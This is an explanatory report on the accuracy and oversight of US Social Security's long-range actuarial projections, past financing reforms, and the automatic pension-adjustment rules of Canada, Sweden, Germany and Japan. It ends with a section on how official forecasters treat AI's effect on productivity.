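Something similar may have happened to the 75-year balance. How Much Can I Afford to Spend in Retirement attributes only 0.07 points of its deterioration between 1983 and 2025 to changes in population data and assumptions. The trustees revised their figures for births, deaths and immigration many times in those 42 years, and the effects nearly offset one another. In the 2026 report, changes to the same inputs lowered the balance by a net 0.44 points in a single year. A small net change over a long period can therefore mean that errors cancelled, or that the trustees had put off an unwelcome revision.

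The 2015 forecasts offer a rough test of the overall balance. The trustees projected a 75-year deficit of 2.68 percent of payroll. That year's technical panel judged their methods and assumptions reasonable, but its own inputs produced a deficit of 3.42 percent, according to its chair's article, *Social Security Technical Panel Concludes Trustees Assumption Reasonable* (Munnell 2015). The Congressional Budget Office projected a deficit of 4.4 percent, with reserves running out in 2029, according to Mark Warshawsky.

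Moving the 75-year window forward adds about 0.06 percentage points a year, so by 2026 these forecasts would have become roughly 3.3, 4.1 and 5.1 percent if nothing else had changed. The trustees' 2026 figure is 4.42 percent, of which 0.16 points come from the 2025 tax law. The panel was closest, even though its mortality assumption has been less accurate than the trustees' so far. It had also assumed fewer births and lower interest rates, which moved its deficit forecast toward the 2026 figure. The trustees predicted the depletion date much better than the Congressional Budget Office did, since their estimate has hardly moved from 2034. All of these comparisons treat the trustees' latest projection as correct, though most of the years it covers are still to come.

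## Who checks and revises the projections?

The errors in projected life expectancy lasted for decades, even though the trustees publish a new projection every year, the chief actuary signs an opinion on it, and outside experts have reviewed the methods several times. The law requires only some of these checks.

### The yearly cycle

Meyerson (2015), in *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security*, traces the annual report to section 201(c) of the Social Security Act. The trustees make the final decisions on its wording and assumptions. They settled the assumptions for the 2026 report in February, and the agency published the results on June 9, with separate memoranda explaining the economic and demographic assumptions. The publication date varies. The 2019 and 2020 reports, for example, both came out on April 22.

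The memoranda make it easy to see what has changed. In the economic memorandum, the Social Security Administration lists seven long-range values next to those from the year before. Six of the intermediate values were the same as in 2025. The seventh, growth in real earnings, rose by 0.01 percentage points only because the projection period had moved forward a year and the mix of workers by age and sex had changed with it.

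Congress has added two duties. Budget Counsel's *Report to the Congress by the Board of Trustees* (2017) reproduces an amendment that requires the trustees to say whether the two funds, separately and together, are in "close actuarial balance", but leaves them to define that phrase. Under *42 U.S.C. § 910*, the trustees must promptly recommend changes to a fund's income or spending if they find that its reserves may fall below 20 percent of a year's cost. The retirement fund, which they expect to run out in 2032, meets that condition.

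### What the chief actuary certifies

The law also requires the report to include an opinion from the chief actuary. Karen Glenn, the chief actuary, certifies in *Statement of Actuarial Opinion* (2026) that the methods follow sound actuarial principles and that the profession generally accepts those methods. Glenn also certifies that the assumptions and the resulting estimates are reasonable, "individually and in combination", for judging the state of the funds.

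Glenn certifies only that the trustees' figures are reasonable, not that they are accurate, the best available, or the ones she would have chosen. Very different sets of assumptions can pass this test. The 2015 technical panel called the trustees' assumptions reasonable, although its own assumptions produced a deficit more than a quarter larger.

The chief actuary must follow the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 32* (2020), which covers social insurance work. Under this standard, actuaries should explain what experience led to each assumption, point out where an assumption departs from recent experience, and warn that later projections may differ materially. But they need only "consider" testing how sensitive the results are or reconciling them with last year's. Stephen Goss, then the chief actuary, and Glenn both sat on the 13-member task force that drafted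 the current version, so the office bound by the standard helped write it.

The standard does not require projections to cover 75 years. If the nature of the risk makes a long-range projection unreliable, an actuary may make only a short-range one and explain why. The federal agency that insures company pensions projects 10 to 20 years ahead. Trouble at a few pension plans can greatly change its outlook, whereas Social Security's costs usually depart from projections gradually. For a new scheme with no track record, actuaries may survey the people it will cover, borrow data from similar schemes or use stand-in values. They should then disclose that they lacked enough data and consider recommending a new analysis once real data are available.

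The chief actuary has some legal protection. Under the law reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Commissioner; Deputy Commissioner; Other Officers*, the commissioner of Social Security appoints the chief actuary but can remove them only for cause, and the chief actuary's work must meet "professional standards of actuarial independence". But the chief actuary reports directly to the commissioner, who is also a trustee, so the person who certifies the trustees' assumptions works for one of them. Most of those assumptions also started as advice from the chief actuary's own office. The chief actuary's opinion therefore protects better against political interference than against the office's own habits.

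### When the actuary disagrees

A chief actuary who disagrees with the trustees' figures cannot change them, but can object publicly. Under the professional standard, the actuary can state that an assumption is unreasonable, or disclaim responsibility for one that someone else chose. Either statement would appear in the trustees' report.

Goss used his opinion in this way in the Social Security Administration's *Statement of Actuarial Opinion* (2019), where he approved the methods and assumptions with an "important caveat". A footnote in the report had referred readers to a passage in the Medicare report about how Social Security affects the whole federal budget. Budget accounts assume that pensions will continue in full after the reserves run out, with the Treasury making up the difference. Goss objected that the law does not allow this and that Congress had never changed the law to permit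 it. The budget accounts therefore included $13.9 trillion of spending that the scheme could not lawfully make.

Goss repeated the objection in the *2020 OASDI Trustees Report* but signed the *2022 OASDI Trustees Report* without it. He was still chief actuary in 2023, so he kept his job after contradicting part of the trustees' report in its own pages. But this was a fairly mild test, because he was defending the report's usual accounting and had approved every assumption. Refusing to call the trustees' fertility rate reasonable would be a much harder test.

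### Why the balance has worsened since 1983

The 1983 reform improved the actuarial balance from −1.82 to 0.02 percent of taxable payroll. By 2026 the balance had fallen to −4.42 percent. Each report since the reform has broken down the change in the balance, and *Disaggregation of Changes in the Long-Range Actuarial Balance* (Chu and Burkhalter, 2026) compiles all 43 breakdowns. The table below adds up their yearly figures and lists improvements and deteriorations separately. Some rows are off by a hundredth or two because of rounding.

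| Cause of change | Improvements | Deteriorations | Net change | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the 75-year window | 0 | −2.49 | −2.51 | 56% |
| Economic data and assumptions | +1.26 | −2.15 | −0.90 | 20% |
| Demographic data and assumptions | +1.31 | −1.82 | −0.51 | 12% |
| Disability data and assumptions | +0.59 | −0.90 | −0.31 | 7% |
| Legislation and regulation | +0.42 | −0.68 | −0.26 | 6% |
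| Methods and programme data | +1.95 | −1.90 | +0.05 | −1% |
| Total | | | −4.44 | 100% |

More than half of the 4.4-point deterioration came from moving the window, not from surprises, so the headline deficits alone overstate the actuaries' errors. Excluding the window and changes in the law, their net revisions come to about 1.7 points in 43 years.

The effect of moving the window does include some surprises, though. It lowered the actuarial balance by 0.03 points in 1984 and by 0.08 points a year in the late 1990s. Each new year at the end of the window lowers the balance more when the trustees expect larger deficits in the distant future, so some of the bad news in the other rows has probably made this row worse too.

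New methods and programme data have had a tiny net effect only because large changes cancelled out. In 2013 the new methods and data improved the balance by 0.35 points while everything else worsened it by 0.40, so the deficit hardly changed. To judge whether such a change was justified, a reader has to read the explanation in that year's report.

The yearly figures also allow a rough test of the suspicion that the actuaries offset unwelcome changes with other revisions. If they did this regularly, demographic and economic revisions would tend to go in opposite directions. That happened in 24 of the 37 reports in which both had a measurable effect, a result expected by chance about one time in 20. But those 24 include all ten reports from 1984 to 1993. Since then the figure has been 14 out of 27, which is about what chance would produce, and this later period covers all of Goss's time as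 chief actuary. The test would miss offsets within a category, such as the higher mortality that balanced part of the fall in fertility in 2026.

The direction of the demographic revisions is more worrying. From 2009 to 2026, they worsened the balance in 14 reports and improved it in only three. Best estimates should turn out too high about as often as too low. Either the population kept changing in unexpected ways that worsened the balance, or the trustees adjusted their assumptions too little each time and had to revise them further in the same direction later. Their slow response to falling birth rates suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

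When the Actuarial Standards Board was revising its standard, it received only one letter on the second draft. The letter proposed requiring actuaries to describe how the balance will change solely because time passes. The reviewers declined, partly because actuaries must already disclose any significant gap between income and cost at the end of the period.

### The outside panels

The Social Security Advisory Board, a bipartisan body that Congress created in 1994, appoints panels of economists, demographers and actuaries to review the trustees' assumptions and methods. The Board's *Download Technical Panels (TPAMs)* (2025) describes a four-year cycle that began in 1999, with an extra panel in 2017 on labour force participation. The sixth regular panel reported in 2019.

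The trustees can ignore a panel's advice. They accepted the 2019 panel's proposal to project births generation by generation, introducing the change in 2021, but rejected its advice on mortality. According to the Social Security Advisory Board's *Board Releases 2019 Final Report of Technical Panel on Assumptions and Methods* (2019), the panel wanted the trustees to assume that mortality would improve faster, in line with the long-run average.

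The actuaries defended their slower rate in the Social Security Administration's *The Future of Mortality, Disability, and Work* (2023), a set of slides for a forum that year. They credited much of the late 20th century's progress to antibiotics and then to falling deaths from heart disease. The remaining causes of death, such as cancer, violence and dementia, are harder to address. More people now survive to old age, but the actuaries saw little evidence that the maximum lifespan is rising. So far, the trustees' slower rate has been more accurate than the panel's.

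The 2019 panel's overall result has held up better. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *2019 Technical Panel Shows Social Security Could Be in Worse Shape* (2019) reports that the panel's assumptions produced a deficit of 3.52 percent of payroll, compared with the trustees' 2.78 percent. By 2026 the trustees' figure had risen by 1.64 percentage points. By Chu and Burkhalter's figures, the moving window accounts for 0.41 points of that increase and changes in the law for 0.45. The remaining 0.78 points are close to the 0.74-point gap between the panel's and the trustees' 2019 figures.

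The trustees reached that result for different reasons, however. The panel's larger deficit came from its economic assumptions, while the trustees' later increases came mainly from revisions to population figures and methods. The trustees' economic revisions slightly improved the balance. The panel was about right on the total, but events have not yet confirmed the economic assumptions behind it.

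A seventh panel was due in 2023, but the board has published no panel report since 2019, and the actuaries cite no later panel in their 2026 memoranda. In August 2023 the board held a one-day forum instead. The Social Security Advisory Board's *The Future of Mortality, Disability, and Work* (2023) lists Goss and Glenn among the speakers, and outside experts such as Steven Popper, a RAND economist who works on decisions under deep uncertainty. The board published recordings and slides from the forum, but these do not replace a panel report, which recommends a value for each assumption.

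The Social Security Advisory Board does not appear to have given a public reason for the missing panel. It was short of members but could still conduct business throughout 2023. It has since focused on how the agency serves the public, and its *What is SSAB?* announces no panel for 2026 either. The trustees therefore made their largest demographic revision since 1983 more than six years after the last full outside review.

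### Empty seats

The Social Security Advisory Board has seven seats. Congress fills four, and the president fills the other three with the Senate's consent. The board's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the three presidential seats have been vacant since 2016, 2018 and 2020.

The board needs four members to conduct business, so with only four in office it needs all of them. In March 2024 a delay in reappointing one member left it without a quorum for 113 days. It cancelled two meetings and postponed several reports, according to the Social Security Advisory Board's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

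President Biden had nominated three people to the Social Security Advisory Board by January 2023, but their Senate hearing took place a year later, according to the board's *Board Members*. Kiplinger's *Social Security Board Nominee Grilled Over Views on Program Reforms* describes senators questioning one of them, Andrew Biggs, about privatization, benefit cuts and a higher retirement age. None of the three joined the board.

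The two public trustee seats have been vacant even longer, since 2015. The public trustees must belong to different parties, and all the other trustees come from the administration. The National Taxpayers Union's *Seven Questions for Social Security Administration Commissioner Bisignano* (2026) calls public trustees an important check and asks whether anyone can trust the assumed birth and death rates without them. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's *A Letter to Congress*, a group of experts argues that the vacancies violate the intent of the law.

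There is little evidence that public trustees make the projections more accurate. Charles Blahous signed some of the over-optimistic reports as a public trustee. But he explained in print why the trustees tend to repeat the previous year's assumptions. Members of an administration have less reason to publish such an explanation. Without public trustees, nobody from outside the government takes part in the final decision.

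### Canada's peer reviewers

Canada's Office of the Chief Actuary reports on the Canada Pension Plan every three years and commissions an outside peer review of every report. According to the International Social Security Association's *Guideline 59. Actuarial valuations of the social security programme*, the three reviewers must be enrolled with the Canadian Institute of Actuaries. The federal and provincial finance ministers endorse the process. They have a practical interest in it because contributions can change by default after a report if ministers fail to agree on a response.

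Canadian readers would notice a missing review because they expect one with every report. The American panels follow a separate calendar, and a Trustees Report looks the same whether or not a panel has met. But the Canadian office commissions the reviews of its own work, and all three reviewers are actuaries, like the people they are checking. The American panels also include economists and demographers, who may question habits that actuaries share.

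No international body can impose either arrangement. *The IAA adopts ISAP2* announces a standard for analysing the finances of social security schemes, which the International Actuarial Association adopted in October 2013. It describes the standard only as a model. National bodies can adopt it, endorse it as an alternative, bring their own rules into line with it or confirm that their rules already match. The standard binds an actuary only where a national body has chosen to apply it.

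### Law, professional duty and custom

Technical panels have no explicit basis in law. The statute that created the advisory board gives it nine functions, including making recommendations on solvency and assessing major studies, but does not mention a panel. The American safeguards compare as follows:

| Safeguard | Main basis | Recent record |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report | Law | Published in June 2026 |
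| Chief actuary's opinion | Law, with professional standards for its content | Signed in 2026 without a caveat |
| Removal of the chief actuary only for cause | Law | In force |
| Two public trustees | Law | Both seats vacant since 2015 |
| Seven-member advisory board | Law | Four members |
| Disclosure of an actuary's disagreement | Professional duty | Used in 2019 and 2020 |
| Disaggregation of change | Custom, which the professional standard encourages | In every report since 1983 |
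| Technical panel every four years | Custom | None since 2019 |

Writing a safeguard into law has not been enough to keep it working. Officials already in office must produce the annual report and the opinion, and anyone can see whether they have. But filling a public trustee's seat requires the president to nominate someone and the Senate to vote, and neither faces a penalty for leaving it empty.

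Some customs have also lasted better than others. The actuaries can produce the disaggregation of change themselves, and they have done so for more than 40 years, although the only instruction in their professional standard is to consider it. A technical panel can be appointed only if a separate board has enough members, staff time and interest to do so. The board let the 2023 panel lapse without breaking any law or having to explain why.

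## When have governments acted on the projections?

Since the 75-year projections began, Congress has made two major repairs to Social Security's finances, in 1977 and 1983. Both times a trust fund was close to running out. The trustees have reported a long-range deficit every year since 1984, and Congress has not closed it. Canada acted about 18 years before its pension fund was due to run out. Sweden, Germany and Japan wrote formulas into law that adjust pensions without a new vote.

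### The repair of 1977

In 1972 Congress tied pensions to consumer prices, and the first automatic increase came in 1975. *Strengthening Social Security for the Long Run* (Gregory, Bethell and colleagues, 2010) explains that a flaw in the formula made pensions for new retirees rise faster than Congress intended. The formula counted inflation twice, because inflation raised both the wages on which a future pension depended and the percentages that turned those wages into a pension. If both went up by 10 percent, the pension went up by 21 percent.

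By 1977 the long-range deficit had reached 8.2 percent of taxable payroll, nearly twice today's. Snee and Ross's *Social Security Amendments of 1977* reports that the actuaries expected the disability fund to run out by early 1979 and the retirement fund in the early 1980s. Congress had known about the problem for some time. The Senate Finance Committee noted that the 1977 Trustees Report was the fourth in a row to find the scheme underfunded in the near term and the long range. An advisory council had recommended correcting the formula in March 1975, and President Ford had sent Congress a bill to do so in June 1976. A subcommittee held hearings on the bill, but Congress took no further action on it.

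President Carter signed a law to repair Social Security's finances in December 1977, a little over a year before the disability fund was due to run out. Snee and Ross report that a House subcommittee had considered a quick fix for only the near-term deficits, leaving the formula until the following year. Congress instead addressed both in the 1977 law. The new formula removed more than half of the long-range deficit, and higher contributions and other changes brought it below 1.5 percent of payroll.

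The repair was supposed to last 50 years, but it failed after about three because the economy did much worse than forecast. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1977 forecasts for 1980 had prices rising by 4.7 percent and real wages by 2.4 percent. Prices actually rose by 13.5 percent, and real wages fell by 4.9 percent. Pensions rose with prices while contributions depended on wages, and the extra inflation of that one year cost the scheme about $13 billion.

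### The deal of 1983

Congress first delayed the retirement fund's shortfall by drawing on other trust funds. In 1980 it moved some of the disability fund's income to the retirement fund, and in 1981 it let the retirement fund borrow from the disability fund and from Medicare's hospital fund. In April 1982 the trustees told Congress that, without a new law, the retirement fund would be unable to pay pensions on time from July 1983 at the latest. The fund borrowed $17.5 billion in late 1982, enough to pay pensions through June 1983.

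In 1981 President Reagan proposed large benefit cuts, which leaders of both parties rejected. He then set up a 15-member commission under the economist Alan Greenspan. By November 1982 its members had unanimously agreed that Social Security needed another $150 billion to $200 billion for 1983–89, and that the 75-year deficit was 1.80 percent of taxable payroll (Greenspan Commission, 1983). They used pessimistic economic assumptions for the first figure and the trustees' intermediate ones for the second. Their caution about the near term is easy to understand after what had happened to the 1977 forecasts.

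Munnell says the commission's first step was to define the shortfall, and she argues that policymakers today need the same confidence in its size. Robert Ball, a former head of Social Security who sat on the commission, gave this step less credit. In a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he wrote that the commission "essentially deadlocked" once it had agreed on the size of the problem. Its last formal meeting, in December, ended without a plan. A few members then negotiated privately with White House officials, while President Reagan and House Speaker Tip O'Neill followed the talks without publicly committing themselves. Ball listed the threat of imminent insolvency among the reasons the talks succeeded.

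Both are probably right. Agreement on the gap gave the negotiators a target for measuring every proposal, though it did not produce a deal. The commission's final table lists what each measure would save by 1989 and over 75 years. Taxing some pensioners' benefits, for example, would bring in $30 billion in the short term and 0.60 percent of payroll in the long term. Twelve of the 15 members voted for a package that met the short-term target and closed about two thirds of the 75-year gap.

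The commission on Social Security reform could not agree on how to close the last third of the 75-year deficit, so Congress had to choose. House Speaker Tip O'Neill thought the decision could wait. The House voted 228 to 202 for a proposal by Jake Pickle of Texas to raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. It voted 296 to 132 against an alternative from Claude Pepper of Florida, who wanted to raise contributions in 2010 instead. President Reagan signed the law on April 20, 1983, less than three months before Social Security's money was due to run out.

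The law relied more on pensioners in the long term than in the short term. Gregory and colleagues calculate that contributors provided 44 percent of the money through 1989 and pensioners 39 percent, with most of the rest coming from newly covered workers. Over 75 years, reductions affecting pensioners made up 70 percent of the improvement and contribution increases only 10 percent. Someone who claims at 62 now gets 70 percent of a full pension, rather than the 80 percent they would have received under the old law.

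Congress raised the retirement age in the 1983 law in response to the distant projection, and the delayed start made the increase easier to pass. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation notes that the increase began to take effect only in 2000 and will not be fully in place until 2027. The people who lost most were in their twenties or younger in 1983. A legislature can give that much notice only if it acts decades before it needs the savings.

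### Three decades of warnings

The 1983 law did not provide for periodic adjustments. The Roosevelt Institute's *1983 v. 2032* recounts that some experts in the 1990s wanted Congress to require them, but Congress never did. The paper also describes a problem that such adjustments might have addressed. In 1983 the scheme collected contributions on 90 percent of covered wages. Pay above the contribution ceiling then grew much faster than pay below it, and the share fell to 82.5 percent. The lost contributions came to about $112 billion in 2025 alone.

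The trustees had meanwhile resumed their warnings. In 1997 they projected a deficit of 2.23 percent of payroll and a depletion date of 2029. That was their eighth report in a row to show significant long-range problems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Financing Reform*. Congress did not act on the three plans that President George W. Bush's commission offered in 2001 or on the recommendations that President Obama's fiscal commission made in 2010.

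Munnell charts the time left before the retirement fund runs out, which has fallen from 68 years in the mid-1980s to six. About 40 years of that drop are due to the passage of time, and the other 20 or so are due to later projections moving the run-out date earlier.

Waiting has made the funding shortfall more expensive to fix. The table shows the immediate and permanent change that would keep the combined funds solvent for 75 years, based on Congressional Research Service figures.

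| Trustees Report | Contribution rise if Congress acts at once (points) | Contribution rise from 2034 (points) | Benefit cut if Congress acts at once | Benefit cut from 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.36 | 4.20 | 21% | 26% |
| 2025 | 3.65 | 4.27 | 22.4% | 25.8% |
| 2026 | 4.25 | 4.90 | 25.2% | 28.5% |

On the latest figures, eight years of delay would add 0.65 percentage points to the required contribution rise, or about 0.08 points a year. For someone earning $60,000, the rise would cost $2,550 a year if it began now and $2,940 if it began in 2034, with the employer paying half. The warnings have had so little effect partly because each year of delay adds only a little to the later cost, while a repair would cost voters a lot now. The required rise has grown by 0.89 points since 2021, mostly because the trustees changed their assumptions and Congress cut the scheme's income. At the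 rate implied by the 2021 report, five years of delay alone would have added about 0.3 points.

The loss of options may matter more than the higher price. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget points out that abolishing the ceiling on taxable earnings would once have made the scheme solvent but would now close only about half the gap. By 2034, even paying new claimants nothing would not save enough to protect people already drawing pensions from cuts.

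In Ripon Advance's *Cassidy, Tillis propose process to save Social Security* (2026), Senator Thom Tillis says that the modest reforms Congress considered in 2010 would have secured the scheme for 75 years, but would now keep it going for less than two more years. The first figure concerns the scheme's long-term balance, while the second concerns how soon it runs short of money. A reform that phases in slowly can greatly improve the 75-year balance and still save hardly anything before 2034.

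Tillis cosponsors the PROMISE Act, which senators from both parties introduced in July 2026. PLANSPONSOR's *Senate Bill Taps Social Security Advisory Board to Kickstart ‘Politically Difficult’ Reform* explains that the Social Security Advisory Board would draft a bill to extend the scheme's solvency. If the board failed to, the majority leaders in Congress would have to introduce one. Any two members from opposite parties could offer their own plan, as long as it kept the scheme solvent for at least 50 years, and Congress would review solvency every 10 years. The PROMISE Act does not itself raise taxes or cut benefits.

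Jeffrey Brown, a finance scholar who once sat on the board, doubts that four members and a small staff can do this job. Andrew Biggs, whom the Senate never confirmed to the board, supports the bill but would prefer a new panel of experts. AARP, the largest lobby for older Americans, opposes fast-tracking a reform, according to FinanceBuzz's *AARP Strongly Objects to a Social Security Proposal in Congress* (2026). Social Security Works (2023) had already argued that a fast track would be unprecedented and that Congress should use its normal procedure. The bill was still a proposal at the start of December 2026.

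### The automatic rules America already has

The Greenspan Commission's members had agreed in principle on an automatic adjustment mechanism, a rule in law that changes contributions or benefits when a measured condition is met, without a new vote. Their mechanism would have raised income or cut spending in a financial crisis. Congress passed a weaker rule, under which pensions rise with prices or average wages, whichever have grown less, if reserves fall below 20 percent of a year's cost. The Congressional Research Service reports that this rule has never been triggered.

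The rule would not help much now. On the current projection, the combined reserves will probably not drop below 20 percent until around the start of 2034, a few months before they run out. The trustees also expect wages to grow faster than prices, in which case the rule would save nothing.

The part of Medicare that pays for doctors and prescription drugs has a stronger rule. Each year the government resets patients' premiums and the Treasury's payments to cover the next year's expected costs. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees therefore describe this fund as adequately financed indefinitely, but they add that its rising costs place growing demands on patients and taxpayers.

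The 22 percent drop in Social Security pensions when the retirement fund runs out is, in effect, another automatic adjustment. The law does not phase in the cut or protect the oldest or poorest recipients.

### Canada: a default if ministers disagree

In 1995 Canada's chief actuary reported that the reserves of the Canada Pension Plan would run out by 2015. Contributions were then 5.4 percent of covered earnings, and he projected that they would have to reach 14.2 percent by 2030. The federal and provincial governments, which share control of the plan, held public consultations in 1996 and agreed on a reform in 1997. They raised contributions quickly, to 9.9 percent by 2003, so that workers in the 2030s would not have to pay 14 percent. They also trimmed some benefits and created an independent board to invest the growing reserves in financial markets.

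The reform also changed what happens after each actuarial report. Every three years the chief actuary calculates the lowest contribution rate that would keep the plan sustainable. If that rate is higher than the one in law, the finance ministers must decide what to do. They can raise contributions, change benefits or agree to leave things alone. If they cannot agree, the law does two things:

- Contributions rise by half of the difference, in steps over three years.
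- Pensions stop rising with prices until the next review.

Suppose the contribution rate in law is 9.9 percent and the actuary calculates that the plan needs 10.5 percent. Without an agreement, the rate would rise by 0.3 points to 10.2 percent, and pensions would go three years without increases. With inflation at 2 percent, that would leave pensions worth about 6 percent less. Workers and pensioners would both lose, so ministers who represent either group have a reason to agree.

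The default has never taken effect, because the actuary's minimum rate has stayed below 9.9 percent. This makes it hard to say how well the default works. The 1997 increase may simply have been large enough that ministers never needed it. When the governments agreed in 2016 to expand the plan, they gave the new benefits their own contributions and default adjustments.

### Sweden: the balance ratio

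Sweden replaced its old pension scheme with a new one in the 1990s, after a severe recession and with the support of five parties. Each worker has an account that records their contributions, although the scheme spends most of the money on current pensions. The accounts normally grow in line with average incomes. That could bankrupt the scheme if the number of workers fell, so in 2001 parliament added a brake. Every year the pensions agency calculates:

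balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) ÷ pension liability

The buffer fund is the scheme's reserves, and the pension liability is everything it owes to workers and pensioners. The contribution asset is an estimate of what future contributions are worth. To get it, the agency multiplies a year's contributions by the average time between the scheme receiving a krona and paying it out, which is a little over 30 years. The agency uses only current data, so it doesn't have to forecast births, wages or deaths for the next 75 years.

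If the ratio falls below 1, accounts and pensions grow more slowly. In an example with invented numbers, contributions are 200 billion kronor a year and stay in the scheme for 32 years, so the contribution asset is 6,400 billion. The buffer fund is 660 billion and the liability is 7,200 billion.

(6,400 + 660) ÷ 7,200 ≈ 0.981

If average incomes rise by 3 percent, the accounts grow by 1.03 × 0.981, or about 1 percent. Pensions already in payment grow by 1.6 percentage points less than the accounts, because the scheme starts pensions at a higher level to pay out that much expected growth in advance. They would therefore fall by about 0.6 percent, instead of rising by 1.4 percent as they would without the brake. Once the ratio is above 1 again, accounts and pensions grow faster than incomes until they have caught up. Pensioners do not get back what they lost in the meantime.

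The brake first took effect after the financial crisis of 2008, when the buffer fund lost more than a fifth of its value. The ratio fell to 0.967, which would have cut pensions by about 4.5 percent in 2010, an election year. Parliament changed the calculation to use a three-year average of the buffer fund. That raised the ratio to 0.983, and pensions fell by 3.0 percent instead. They fell by another 4.3 percent in 2011 and by 2.7 percent in 2014, with increases in between. At the low point in 2011, pensions were about 6 percent lower than they would have been without the brake. The government also cut income tax for pensioners in those years, which moved part of the cost to the state budget.

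Pensions had caught up with incomes by 2018. Parliament had kept the brake through this first real test, but by then had softened it a second time. Since 2017, only a third of any shortfall below 1 has counted in a given year. In the example above, pensions would now rise by 0.7 percent instead of falling by 0.6 percent. A shortfall would take longer to correct, but pensioners would have more time to adjust.

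### Germany and Japan: formulas with limits

German pensions follow wages. In 2004 parliament added a sustainability factor, which slows their growth when there are more pensioners for each contributor:

factor = 1 + 0.25 × (1 − this year's ratio of pensioners to contributors ÷ last year's ratio)

If the ratio rises by 2 percent, the factor is 0.995, and pensions grow by about half a percentage point less than they otherwise would. The 0.25 sets how much of the cost of ageing pensioners bear through slower increases, and contributors or taxpayers have to cover the rest.

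Together with another brake, adopted in 2001, the factor had a large effect. The standard pension fell from about 53 percent of average earnings in the early 2000s to about 48 percent by the middle of the next decade. But politicians repeatedly stepped in. They suspended the 2001 brake for 2008 and 2009 so that pensions could rise faster. In 2009, when the recession threatened to pull wages down, they guaranteed that pensions would never fall in cash terms. A 2018 law stopped the formula from lowering the standard pension below 48 percent of average earnings until 2025. In December 2025 parliament extended this floor to 2031, with the federal budget paying the extra cost.

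Japan's 2004 pension reform raised contributions to the employees' scheme a little every year until they reached 18.3 percent in 2017, where the law fixed them. To fit benefits to that income, the reform provided for pensions to grow more slowly than wages or prices until the scheme was projected to balance for about a century. The reduction was originally about 0.9 percentage points a year, to account for fewer contributors and longer lives. If inflation were 2 percent, pensions would rise by 1.1 percent.

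The contribution increases went ahead on schedule, but the slower growth in pensions did not. By law, the reduction cannot take pensions below the previous year's cash level, so it could have little effect while prices were flat or falling. Politicians had also declined to cut pensions when prices fell around 2000, and the government had to remove the resulting excess first. It first applied the reduction in 2015, 11 years after the reform. Since 2018 it has carried forward any part it cannot apply for use in later years.

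The delay has benefited today's pensioners at the expense of later ones. The government had planned for the standard pension to fall from 59 percent of average take-home pay in 2004 to about 50 percent by 2023, and then stop falling, but in 2024 it was 61 percent. That year's official review projected that if the economy continued as it had for the previous 30 years, the pension would not fall to about 50 percent until 2057, and the flat-rate basic pension would lose the most. A law passed in June 2025 leaves the main decision on protecting the basic pension until after the next review, due in 2029.

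### Distant warnings and near deadlines

The American record suggests that legislators act when a deadline is close, and that a long-range projection then influences what they do. Congress is unlikely to have raised the retirement age in the spring of 1983 without the risk of missed payments that July. If it had not had the 75-year estimate, it might have stopped after covering the shortfall of the 1980s, as O'Neill wanted.

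Canada is the main evidence that a distant warning can be enough to make governments act. Its governments had to review contributions on a fixed schedule, and the actuary gave them a figure that voters could understand, a contribution rate of 14.2 percent. American trustees report every year, but nobody has to make a decision in response. It also helped that Canadian governments were already cutting deficits in the mid-1990s and that contributions were due to rise anyway. One country's experience can't show which of these factors mattered most.

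The automatic rules differ mainly in who pays and in how easily politicians can soften them.

| Country | What sets off the adjustment | Who pays | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The plan needs a higher rate and ministers cannot agree | Contributors and pensioners | Never used |
| Sweden | Balance ratio below 1 | Workers, through their accounts, and pensioners | Cut pensions in 2010, 2011 and 2014; parliament softened it twice |
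| Germany | More pensioners per contributor | Pensioners, in part | Lowered pensions relative to earnings; a floor now limits it until 2031 |
| Japan | Fewer contributors and longer lives | Pensioners | First applied 11 years after the reform |

All four rules are still law. Three have taken effect, but none exactly as first written. Politicians were most likely to interfere when a formula would visibly cut cash pensions. Slower pension growth met less resistance, which may be why the German formula had most of its effect in years when pensions were still rising.

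### Should a formula decide?

A pension cut is a choice about who should bear a loss, and critics argue that voters should be able to hold someone responsible for it. An automatic rule lets politicians blame a formula, and it binds people who were too young to vote when parliament passed it. The formula also contains political choices that look technical. The 0.25 in Germany's formula divides the cost of ageing between generations, but few voters could say where the number came from or what a different one would cost them.

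Defenders reply that elected legislators wrote these rules and can change them, as they have in Sweden, Germany and Japan. To do so, they must pass a law in public and either find the money elsewhere or openly leave younger people to pay. Canada's version is least open to the objection, because the formula applies only after elected ministers have failed to decide.

The critics' case is also weaker because the alternative to a formula is not always a vote. In the United States, the alternative is a 22 percent cut in 2032 under a law that Congress has left in place for decades, and if nothing changes, the cut will take effect without a vote in Congress.

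## What do official projections assume about AI?

The Social Security trustees make no separate allowance for AI. They assume output per hour will grow by 1.63 percent a year in the long run, the same rate they used in 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other official forecasters include a small AI effect.

### Why the actuaries left the rate alone

The Social Security Administration actuaries' 2026 economic memorandum describes a dispute about why productivity growth slowed after 2007. The economist Robert Gordon argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and a few other inventions made growth unusually fast between 1920 and 1970, and that nothing as powerful has appeared since or is likely to soon. Erik Brynjolfsson and his coauthors expect growth to recover. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy,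 keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They expect growth to be slow at first, while companies invest in AI and learn to use it.

The actuaries accept part of Brynjolfsson's case. They describe "an emerging consensus" that AI is a general-purpose technology. They also cite a 2025 study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found that AI could raise productivity growth substantially in the coming decade. But they see no agreement on how large the effect will be or how long it will last.

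They keep 1.63 percent because an AI boost would help lift productivity growth from its slow recent pace to the long-run average they already assume. How much of a boost the assumption can absorb depends on how fast productivity would grow without AI. From 2007 to 2019 it grew by 1.20 percent a year. If that is still the underlying rate, AI could add up to 0.43 percentage points a year for the rest of the century without making the assumption too low. If the underlying rate is already 1.63 percent, any boost from AI would push growth above the assumption.

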